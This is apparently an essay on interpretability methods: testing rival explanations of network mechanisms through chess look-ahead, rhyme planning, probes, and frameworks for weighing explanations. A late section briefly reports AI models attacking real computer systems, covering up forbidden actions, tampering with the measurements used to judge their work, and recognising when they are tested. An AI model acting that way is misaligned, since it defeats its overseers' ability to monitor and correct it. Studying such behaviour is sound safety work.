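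Sun and Toneva tested this method on models with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So the method distinguished mechanisms that accuracy could not, and it also showed that some were more alike than others.

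Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for IOI. Average congruity on this task was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with the earlier studies but doesn't strongly confirm them, because the families also differ in training data and design, and either could make their activations less alike. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between them were still low on that task, the 0.13 would be little evidence that they use different circuits for IOI.

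The method also uses a circuit to determine which components it may alter, so if several circuits fit a model equally well, the choice of circuit could affect the result. A high score shows only that two models share a mechanism, not that the published description of that mechanism is correct. The method is most promising where researchers can build a network for each rival explanation, as Sun and Toneva did for the six algorithms. They can't build one for an explanation nobody has thought of, but a model that resembles none of the candidates would suggest that such an explanation exists.

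### What a useful record of failed searches would contain

A statement that researchers could not think of another explanation is almost worthless as evidence, because it doesn't show how likely they were to find one. A better record would start with what they counted as a different explanation, which they would have to decide before searching. Otherwise they could dismiss an inconvenient alternative as a variant of their own explanation, or make the search look more thorough by rejecting many versions of the same bad idea.

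The record would also describe who searched, how long they spent and what kinds of explanation their methods could find. For example, a search over sets of attention heads cannot show that the MLPs perform the computation. Repeating a search adds little if every attempt misses the same kinds of explanation, so people who expect the favoured explanation to be wrong should carry out some of the searches. The record should include every rival that does as well as the favoured explanation, even those the researchers find implausible.

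Most importantly, researchers should measure how often a search for a rival mechanism succeeds when one exists. They could build networks that contain a known second mechanism, hide this from the searchers and count how often the searchers find it. Dellsén's formula gives the success rate a search needs. If the prior probability of no rival is 0.2, the search must find more than 75% of existing rivals before its failure makes "no rival" more likely than not. If the prior is 0.02, roughly the share of small networks with a single mapping, it must find about 98%. To establish a rate of 98% with 95% confidence, the searchers would have to find 149 planted rivals without missing one.

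Even then, the planted mechanisms would be ones that somebody had thought of, and searches would probably find stranger ones less often. Researchers could estimate how much less often by taking explanations for which an earlier search had found no rival, testing them years later with better tools, and counting the rivals they find.

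## Ruling out shallow strategies in claims about planning and meaning

Few studies measure how often their searches would find a rival mechanism if one existed. When researchers claim that a network plans ahead or works with meaning, they usually take the more modest step of naming a shallow strategy that could produce the same behaviour and showing that it doesn't adequately explain what the network does. How much this supports the richer account depends on how good the shallow strategy was and whether the richer account predicted anything that a better shallow strategy would not.

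### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search over moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It chooses a move in a single pass, yet its rating on Lichess is above 2600. The favoured explanation is that in some positions the network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the present one. The shortcut explanation is that it applies many rules of thumb about the current position, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

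The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook is not there yet.

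Jenner and colleagues had three kinds of evidence that it does:

- **Patching.** They replaced the activation at one square with its value from a slightly altered board. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move a lot but hardly affected the weaker network. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.
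- **Attention.** One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Deleting that single connection did more harm than deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together.
- **Probing.** A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

The weaker network is a much better shortcut than guessing, because it has learned real chess. But its failure on these puzzles excludes only the rules of thumb it learned. Leela is a stronger player and may have better ones. For example, it might recognise "sacrifice here, mate there" as one familiar pattern. A network that did this would still need to represent the mating square, so patching that square would worsen its play and a probe could find the square.

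Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. They left the connection to its starting square intact, so the network could still consider the move but not its consequences. They did the same for knights and bishops. This cut the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. A sufficiently detailed pattern detector might do that too, but it would then be close to a limited form of look-ahead.

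The three kinds of evidence are less independent than they look, because they all come from the same filtered puzzles and the researchers modelled the probe on L12H12. After filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of puzzles, up from 47%. The effects were weaker when the two moves landed on different squares.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found signs of moves as far ahead as the seventh, and damaging the squares of one winning line often made the network switch to another. These results are consistent with both look-ahead that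 works differently in different positions and a set of specialised pattern detectors. The opponent's replies did not have a large direct effect in any type of puzzle when they landed on a square of their own, which is some evidence against the idea that Leela simulates the game move by move. Jenner and colleagues had suggested that the replies may simply be obvious in these puzzles.

In a later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) questioned whether look-ahead and rules of thumb are mutually exclusive explanations. They read off the move that each layer of Leela would choose if it were the last, and found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. These puzzles also showed all three signs of look-ahead, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. In 68.3% of the forgotten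 puzzles, Leela had replaced the right move with a quiet one, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Most of the right moves were checks or captures, so a push towards aggression would favour them even in a network without look-ahead. The 71.7% figure is therefore better evidence that a preference for safety decides the final move than that look-ahead found the right one. But if both conclusions are right, Leela looks ahead and also follows rules of thumb, which sometimes override the look-ahead. Ruling out the claim that Leela uses only rules of thumb would then not show that look-ahead determines its moves.

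### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model can continue "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The favoured explanation is that it picks candidate rhymes at the line break and then writes the second line to end on one of them. A shallower possibility is that it writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

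Improvisation is a strong shortcut here because it could produce the same couplets, so Anthropic's researchers had to look inside the model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activations into features that they could suppress or strengthen. At the line break they found features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

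The change in the middle of the line is the most telling result. An improvising model has no target until it reaches the last word, so an injection at the line break should not turn "like a starving" into "a powerful". But the injection shows only that the model can write towards an injected word, and the researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, so outsiders can't check it.

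An attempt to repeat the experiment on open models shows how easily a test can fail to rule out the shortcut. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma 2 2B four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Suppressing the natural rhyme and injecting "around" at one token raised the probability of "around" to 46%, but doing so at any other token had almost no effect. The effective token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, so an improvising model would respond in the same way. Jacopin first presented the spike as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, but a correction added in July 2026 reports that the intervention has no effect at the line break in either of the models Jacopin studied.

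Jacopin had also tried six simpler ways of changing the rhyme without a transcoder, and all of them failed. This seemed to show that a transcoder was necessary, but Maar and colleagues had already changed rhymes in 23 open models with one of the simplest methods available. In the July correction, Jacopin narrowed the claim to the six methods tested.

Maar and colleagues took the average difference between activations on lines with two different rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. However, steering worked consistently only at the last word of the first line, which is the word the second line has to rhyme with. If the first line ends with "wing" and steering makes that word look like an "-ight" word, a model that attends to it only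 when it needs a rhyme will end the second line with "light" without having planned to.

Their second test avoids this problem. They gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked it to supply the final word again. If the model had chosen the earlier words in the line to fit its rhyme, those words should still make that rhyme more likely. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other rhyme sounds appeared.

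A shared topic could explain some of this, since a couplet that begins with the night sky may lead to "light" anyway. Comparing steered and unsteered lines with the same opening helps to test this, but the steering may change the topic as well as the sound. A model could also pass the test by preparing for the rhyme only a word or two ahead, as in "bathed in a golden light".

The other evidence suggests that long-range planning is less common than the steering results imply. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui decoded the upcoming rhyme at the line break in three model families, more easily in larger models. When they patched activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines planning as requiring that the same representation help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. By this standard,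 some models plan in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" comes next. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

These findings can be reconciled if most open models keep the rhyme sound available from the first line but use it mainly near the end of the second. This would involve more planning than pure improvisation, but much less than choosing "rabbit" at the line break and building a sentence around it. Claude 3.5 Haiku may choose the word in advance at least some of the time, but the findings from open models don't show that it does so routinely.

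### A probe that had to beat four baselines

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) controls for shortcuts more strictly than any of these experiments. Sion asked whether a language model represents the path it decides not to take. Each prompt described a small network of states with two possible first moves, A and B, leading along separate branches to rewards. The model, Gemma-4-31B, answered with one letter. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the rejected branch from an activation recorded just before the answer.

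The original target, the last state on the rejected branch, could be found by a shortcut because it was the state with the smallest reward in the prompt in all 300 pilot cases. Sion replaced it with a state in the middle of the branch, chosen from six candidates. The probe succeeded only if it was right on both prompts in a pair whose rejected branches differed. Independent random guesses would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

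Sion decided in advance that the probe had to outperform each of four baselines, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each difference above zero. In the final test, the probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right.

| Baseline | Pairs right | Probe's advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A probe given only the average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.0% | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.8) |
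| The same probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.0) |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 (−22.0 to −12.9) |
| Identifying the other states and choosing from what is left | 2.0% | 0.1 (−1.6 to 2.0) |

If Sion had required only the first comparison, the probe would have passed while scoring below chance.

The failure doesn't show that the model ignores rejected paths, because the probe could not reliably identify even the states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. In exploratory work, an improved probe got about 69% of pairs right. But there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, and a decoder that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other got 82%. The improved probe's result could therefore have come entirely from information about the chosen path.

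Sion then redesigned the task so that elimination could not work. The rejected branch now split in two, and the paired prompts differed in which fork led to a reward. The model's choice and the activations representing the two candidates were the same for both prompts. A probe that used only these would give both prompts the same answer and be right exactly half the time. The probe could do better if the model's state just before its answer carried information about the rejected path.

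The probe's accuracy on the rejected path was 52.1%, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.18). This time the probe passed its checks, finding the first state on the chosen branch among 12 candidates 88.6% of the time and the continuation of the chosen path 75.6% of the time. When Sion changed the order of the rules so that the candidates' activations could differ between the prompts, accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3%, but some of that information may have come from the candidates.

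Sion describes these follow-ups as exploratory and did not run a new confirmatory test. If the true advantage was only about two points, a test with 600 new sets of prompts would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting it. The study therefore gives a clear negative result for one probe but is inconclusive about the model. Even a positive result would not have ruled out rival explanations, since the model could work backwards from the rewards without ever simulating a path.

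The definition of chance nearly caused a false positive too. In the redesigned task, Sion first planned to compare the share of pairs with both answers right against 25%, which assumes that the probe's two answers are independent. But a probe that always changes its answer between the two prompts gets both right half the time, even with no information about the path. In simulations, such a probe passed the original test every time. Sion corrected the test before recording the model's activations.

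### Evidence from behaviour alone

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the view that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They favour the explanation that models form more abstract representations of what an instruction means, though they did not examine the models' internals. They described invented languages to five models, without giving examples, and designed the rules so that the right output would look nothing like ordinary text. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

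Three groups of tasks each removed a different shortcut:

- **Repeating the prompt.** One prompt listed rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2% in the first case and 57% in the second.
- **Choosing related words.** The models had to add an irrelevant verb after each verb. When the instructions also said that the two should be unrelated in meaning, the pairs became less similar in all five models.
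- **Reusing familiar symbols.** In the hardest translation task, the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with its "thinking" mode on had a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it occasionally translated everything correctly. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

The first comparison is the least ambiguous, because showing the letter pairs clearly isn't enough to make most models use them. (Llama, the only model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.) The translation result is more ambiguous. Qwen did much worse with thinking mode off, so its success may depend on writing out the substitutions one at a time. A program that applied the rules mechanically would score perfectly without representing what a mother or a cat is. Part of the analysis also used random strings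 as the comparison for closeness to the answer key, which is a weak standard.

Zimmerman and colleagues base their argument on agreement between the tasks. No single surface pattern explains all three results, and they found no relevant matches when they searched large training datasets for the prompts and answers. The agreement adds less support if the same untested explanations predict all three results. In the earlier example, one result that was three times as probable under the favoured explanation as under the catch-all raised the favoured explanation's probability from 0.4 to 0.67. Three such results would raise it to 0.95 if they were independent under each hypothesis, but only to 0.67 if the same third of the catch-all predicted them all.

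One such rival is a general routine for applying rules stated in a prompt, and this routine would succeed on every task. Zimmerman and colleagues don't regard it as a rival, because they think following a sufficiently new instruction requires some representation of its content. Their view is reasonable, but it makes "meaning" a rather broad category. They acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism from the outputs, and they don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding.

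### Old models as shortcuts

A shortcut can be easy to defeat because it describes an earlier generation of models. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, criticise an argument they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
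3. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's work in 1957 that the surface statistics of strings can't capture such a system.
4. Therefore language models don't capture it either.

Simple Markov models, which predict each word from the few before it, could not tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, because its word combinations almost never occur. Futrell and Mahowald say that citing this failure against modern models is like using the Wright brothers' flights to prove that jets can't cross the Atlantic. They argue that a model trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as children who learn language from sound don't represent only sound. What a modern model has learned is an empirical question. They mention recurrent networks that learned to form questions with a rule based on word order, and models that learned a rule based on sentence structure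 from the same data with a different training objective.

Zimmerman and colleagues defend language models by arguing that the failures of Markov models don't show that modern models lack structure, but those failures don't show that modern models have it either. Showing that GPT-4o does more than track which words occur together rules out a Markov-like account of it, but leaves open much more capable shallow accounts, such as flexible templates learned from millions of examples of people following instructions. Zimmerman and colleagues can fairly answer that many people still hold the Markov-like view and should care that it has been ruled out.

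The puzzle filter in the Leela study has a milder version of this weakness. A smaller chess network is a much stronger baseline than a Markov model, but its failure to solve a puzzle doesn't rule out that a larger network could solve it with rules of thumb alone.

### How the cases compare

| Claim | Strength of the shortcut | Independence of the tests | Most discriminating prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
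| Leela looks ahead | Fairly strong: a weaker chess network | Limited: the main tests share a network and a puzzle filter | Leela uses what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached |
| Models plan rhymes | Strong: improvisation can give the same couplets | Good: several teams, methods and models | Changing the planned rhyme changes earlier words |
| A model represents rejected paths | Strong: one text baseline far outscored the probe | Limited: one model and closely related probes | The probe's answer changes when only the rejected path does |
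| Models use meaning | Weak: surface patterns of words | Moderate: varied tasks, but only outputs | The same letter pairs have different effects when listed and when assigned a role |

The constructed-language study has some of the largest effects, but its inference to a mechanism is the weakest, because a good rule-following routine would also produce those effects. Sion's design excludes more alternatives than the others, but it found no evidence for the representation it was built to detect. The rhyme experiments have the best match between shortcut and prediction, and they also show why it helps to have several teams study the same question. Without that overlap, Jacopin's spike might still be mistaken for a replication, and Anthropic's examples might seem typical of language models in general.

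The case for Leela's look-ahead is the strongest of the four, at least as a claim about some tactical positions. The main remaining alternative is that the network relies on a large store of tactical patterns. Researchers could test this more directly by building positions that almost never arise in real games but still contain a short forced win, and checking that these don't resemble common patterns. A network that looks ahead should still find many of the wins, and the square of the third move should still matter, whereas a network that relies on stored patterns should do much worse.

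## Views on how to weigh leftover effects against untested rivals

Until somebody tests whether Leela relies on stored patterns, researchers have to decide how much to claim for its look-ahead. They face the same decision whenever the favoured explanation accounts for more of an effect than a shortcut does but nobody has tested the other rivals. There are at least four views on how to decide. They differ mainly in whether they treat an explanation as an estimate, a theory, a series of separate findings or a tool.

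### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation like a quantity that a statistician estimates from data. An estimate means little unless people know what it is an estimate of, so researchers first have to make three choices:

- **The queries.** These are the questions about the network that the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts. "What does the network output on this prompt?" is a query, and so is "What would it output if we set this neuron to 1?"
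- **The admissible explanations.** These might be all sets of attention heads, or all linear probes.
- **The error measure.** This determines how much a wrong answer costs.

Each admissible explanation has an average error over the queries, and the best explanation is the one with the lowest. Familiar scores fit this pattern. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 minus the average error when the queries are swaps and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1. The task is "identifiable" if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, the study should report all of them.

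The researchers illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, neurons A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals the input, and either neuron would be enough by itself. There are four possible circuits, and setting everything outside a circuit to zero gives its predictions. If the two inputs are equally common, the circuits are wrong this often:

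| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits, "A only", "B only" and the one with both neurons, do equally well on ordinary inputs. Forcing each neuron to 1 distinguishes them, because each single-neuron circuit leaves out the effect of changing the other neuron. Only the circuit with both neurons is correct in every case.

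Extra queries solved the problem here because the network contains two sufficient pathways. Ties can also arise because the admissible explanations are too flexible, as when a powerful probe can fit the same labels in many ways. Restricting the explanations, for example to simpler probes, then helps more than extra queries.

A team can make an explanation unique by considering fewer candidates, but not by asking fewer queries, because removing queries never rules out an explanation. If a team had considered only "neither neuron" and "A only", the second would have been the only one to answer every query correctly. The framework does not prevent this, but the team would have to report that it considered only two circuits, and readers could treat that as an assumption.

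The recommended workflow has six steps:

1. State the behaviour, the inputs, the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure.
2. Report how much error remains under the best explanation. If it is large, no explanation of the chosen kind fits well.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report the whole set.
4. Report how much the result varies with the random seed, the data, the interventions and the analysis.
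5. Compare the result with null models.
6. Say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

The researchers don't require papers to use the notation, and they exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. They also distinguish problems that people often lump together as "fragility". More data reduces random variation in an estimate, but it doesn't help if several explanations fit equally well or if the study measured the wrong thing. For example, a study might test whether a probe can read a concept from the activations when the claim is that the network computes the concept.

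The main weakness of this view is that much of the catch-all lies outside the admissible explanations. A circuit might be the only set of attention heads that fits, while the MLPs do most of the computation. A large remaining error would suggest that the researchers had admitted too few kinds of explanation, but a small one doesn't show that they admitted enough, because even "A only" has no error on ordinary inputs.

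Reporting the whole set is also unrealistic for large models, because a network with only six hidden neurons had more than 45,000 explanations. A team could instead run several searches and report the resulting circuits, including what they share and how they differ. The team should describe these circuits as a sample from the set.

Someone might object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever questions people ask about it. The researchers answer that they don't need to deny this, because anyone looking for that algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. This seems right, and it makes the framework useful even to people who reject its pragmatic view of explanation.

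### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the one that explains it better. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set out what "better" should mean for neural networks. They do so partly because two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model that described incompatible mechanisms.

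They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, so a virtue is supposed to be evidence rather than a matter of taste. They list more than a dozen virtues and consider three the most important for choosing between explanations.

**Fruitfulness** is how probable the explanation makes data that researchers did not have when they came up with it. Successful discriminating predictions and usefulness on practical tasks both count as fruitfulness.

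There are several ways to measure simplicity, and they can give different results. One can count the things an explanation mentions, measure the length of its description, or find the shortest program that generates it. Counting is the crudest, because an MLP layer with thousands of neurons and a single attention head each count as one thing.

**Hard to vary** means that no small change to the explanation would improve this score:

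score = log(probability of the observed data under the explanation) − complexity

Suppose complexity is measured in bits, and each head added to a circuit adds the number of bits needed to name one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which is about 7.2. An extra head then improves the score only if it makes the data more than 144 times as probable. Over 1,000 independent prompts, this requires an average increase in probability of only 0.5% per prompt. Researchers can generate as many IOI prompts as they like, so the penalty soon becomes negligible, and a small artefact of the ablation method could wrongly justify another head.

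A less familiar virtue is co-explanation, which is how much more probable an explanation makes the observations together than it would if they were unrelated. For example, one theory might say that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. It gives heads on any single toss a probability of 1/2, as a fair coin would. But it also gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think induction heads explain more because models reuse them for many tasks. They rate circuit explanations well for accuracy but poorly for co-explanation, because researchers usually study one task at a time.

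Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the network. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. If an explanation correctly identifies large groups of inputs that the network handles alike, a much shorter proof can guarantee nearly the same accuracy. A valid proof cannot give a false guarantee even if the explanation is wrong, though the guarantee may be weak. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

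The network with neurons A and B is a hard case for this view. "A only" and "B only" are mirror images, so any rule that treats the two neurons equally must give both circuits the same score. Both are also simpler than the correct answer, "A and B", so simplicity favours the wrong circuits. A defender could correctly reply that "A only" would fail on fruitfulness, because it makes a false prediction about what happens when someone forces B to 1, but then the new experiment is what settles the question.

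It is also unclear whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be true. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains its own explanation, which is the steps by which it computes its output. They distinguish an explanation whose intermediate steps match the network's from one that only gives the same outputs. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and think that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless if people can't.

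If the conjecture is true, simple explanations may deserve somewhat more credence. But if a network relies on many overlapping rules of thumb, as it could, a simple explanation would probably omit most of them. Training rewards a network for good predictions, not for having few working parts, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that networks aren't always economical. Simplicity is therefore more useful for choosing which explanation to test first than for deciding which one to believe.

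### Separate evidence for separate claims

Hu and colleagues are less concerned with choosing between explanations than with stopping researchers from using evidence for a weak claim to support a stronger one. Besides separating a component's relevance from its role and from the way roles depend on one another, they want researchers to question their measurements and their choice of what to study. Their principles amount to six questions:

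| Question | Why researchers shouldn't take the answer for granted |
|---|---|
| Does the result depend on the measurement? | Patching results can change with the way researchers corrupt the prompt |
| Is this the right kind of object to study? | In the prefrontal cortex, task information remains readable after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it |
| Does the system use the information? | Many visual areas of the brain carry information about an object's category, but only some of it predicts how people categorise the object |
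| What does the component do? | Several different roles can explain the same drop after ablation |
| How do the components depend on one another? | Two parts may work separately, back each other up or restore each other |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | Separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features within much the same subspace |

A single study doesn't have to answer all six questions, and researchers may return to earlier ones as they learn more. For instance, if the attention heads differ between models but the algorithm stays the same, the algorithm may have been the better thing to study.

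The best argument for this view is that more evidence of one kind can't make up for a lack of another. A circuit may recover 99% of an effect even if the description of every head in it is wrong. Likewise, a large effect may remain after a shortcut is defeated even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, what should change, and what should stay the same. Predicting what should stay the same is especially useful for ruling out general damage to the network.

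These questions resemble those raised by a common definition in the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Under this definition, showing that the parts matter is only a first step. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for bringing philosophy into the field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites that paper as a call for a pragmatic approach, so someone can be interested in the philosophy of mechanisms without accepting the staged approach of Hu and colleagues.

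The six questions provide no standard for how much evidence is enough and no guidance on what to do when two explanations pass at every stage. A team could answer all six for its own circuit without testing another circuit. Hu and colleagues would partly avoid this problem, because they want interventions that distinguish between the proposed accounts of what a component does.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

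Shlegeris, the causal scrubbing co-author who now prefers practical tests, writes in his review of the Redwood Research post that he doesn't think anyone has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. He doesn't expect interpretability research to produce one either. He adds, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations".

The tasks he suggests for testing methods that use a model's internals include training a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision, and detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge its work. Researchers can set up such tasks so that they know the right answers independently of any explanation. They can then count how many cases of tampering a detector finds without assigning a prior to the catch-all.

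The co-author who regretted trusting causal scrubbing scores suggested a compromise in which researchers could search for explanations that score well on causal scrubbing, then judge them by whether they help people construct inputs that fool the model or tell apart the mechanisms it uses. Similarly, developers train language models to predict web text, although they want models that understand language and write well.

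In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that researchers can check on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems they care about. The team tries simple methods first and adds complexity only when they fail. A shortcut's defeat then justifies using a more complicated method, but researchers don't have to conclude that the complicated account is true.

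Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand networks' mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

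Such investigations show that practical work can't always avoid the problem of untested rivals. An investigator has to find out what caused a cover-up, while a monitor only has to catch future ones. Two explanations, that the model was trying to finish the task and that it was trying to avoid a penalty, might fit the incident equally well but call for different changes to its training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a usefulness score can also mislead without a null model. Suppose researchers push a model's activations along a direction labeled "honesty", and the share of false answers falls from 20% to 12%. If equally hard pushes in random directions lower it to 13% on average, the honesty direction accounts for only one of the eight percentage points. The intervention is still useful, but someone who believed the label would expect it to work in situations where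 a random push would not.

Other critics worry about the effects of pursuing a measurable target. The review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports Google DeepMind's approach, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which simple steering revealed behaviour that elaborate methods miss. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the team's leader Neel Nanda, also presents work on whether that model recognised when it was being tested as an influential example. But the review warns of Goodhart's law, by which a proxy tends to drift from the real goal as people optimise it. New test cases would catch some of this drift, unless they share the proxy's flaws.

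*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that scoring by intervention crowds out understanding. Its example is a tool that translates a model's activations into text and may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Anthropic uses such translations in monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a clear use in advance, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted theirs. This is a decent reason to keep funding basic research, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular circuit is right.

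### One study under the four views

In a hypothetical study, a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and "Near the keys, the cabinet" with "is". The favoured explanation is a circuit that finds the grammatical subject and passes on whether it is singular or plural. The shortcut is a smaller circuit that does the same for the first noun. When everything else is ablated, the shortcut recovers 70% of the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs, and the favoured circuit recovers 90%.

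The shortcut leaves 30 points unexplained, and the favoured circuit recovers 20 points more, leaving 10. Nobody has tested a rival rule that makes the verb agree with the latest noun outside a prepositional phrase (such as "to the cabinet" or "near the keys"). This rule gives the right verb on every prompt in the study, so it might also recover 90%.

On the statistical view, the team could claim that its circuit fits better than the shortcut on these prompts and under this ablation, if the 20-point gap exceeds the uncertainty. The shortcut's score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A shortcut that works perfectly on 85% of the prompts and exactly reverses the logit difference on the other 15% recovers 70%, but it would recover nothing on an even mix. Next, the team would repeat the search with different samples of prompts, collect every circuit that scores about 90%, and find interventions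 on which those circuits give different results. The team should also check whether the missing 10 points shrink when circuits may leave out parts of the MLPs or include more of them.

Someone who relies on explanatory virtues can't conclude much from the 70% and 90% figures, because neither measures complexity. It also isn't obvious which of the two remaining rules is simpler. "Use the subject" is shorter for a linguist, but a network has to work out what the subject is, and it may need less machinery to skip nouns after prepositions. The team could say it prefers the subject account if, for example, the same heads also help with other grammatical tasks. The natural next step is to try a new kind of sentence, such as "The keys that the guard holds". A model that uses the subject should continue with "are", while one that uses the latest noun outside a prepositional phrase would continue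 with "is", because that noun is "guard".

By Hu and colleagues' principles, the team could claim that the circuit's heads together carry most of the information behind the choice of verb, at least under this ablation, but could not yet call any head a "subject finder". To test that role, the team could record the supposed subject signal on "The keys that the guard holds" and insert it into "Near the keys, the cabinet". If the signal marks the first noun as the subject, the model should switch from "is" to "are", while the information about which nouns are plural should stay the same. Under the preposition rule, the signal would mark the second noun in both sentences, so the verb should not change.

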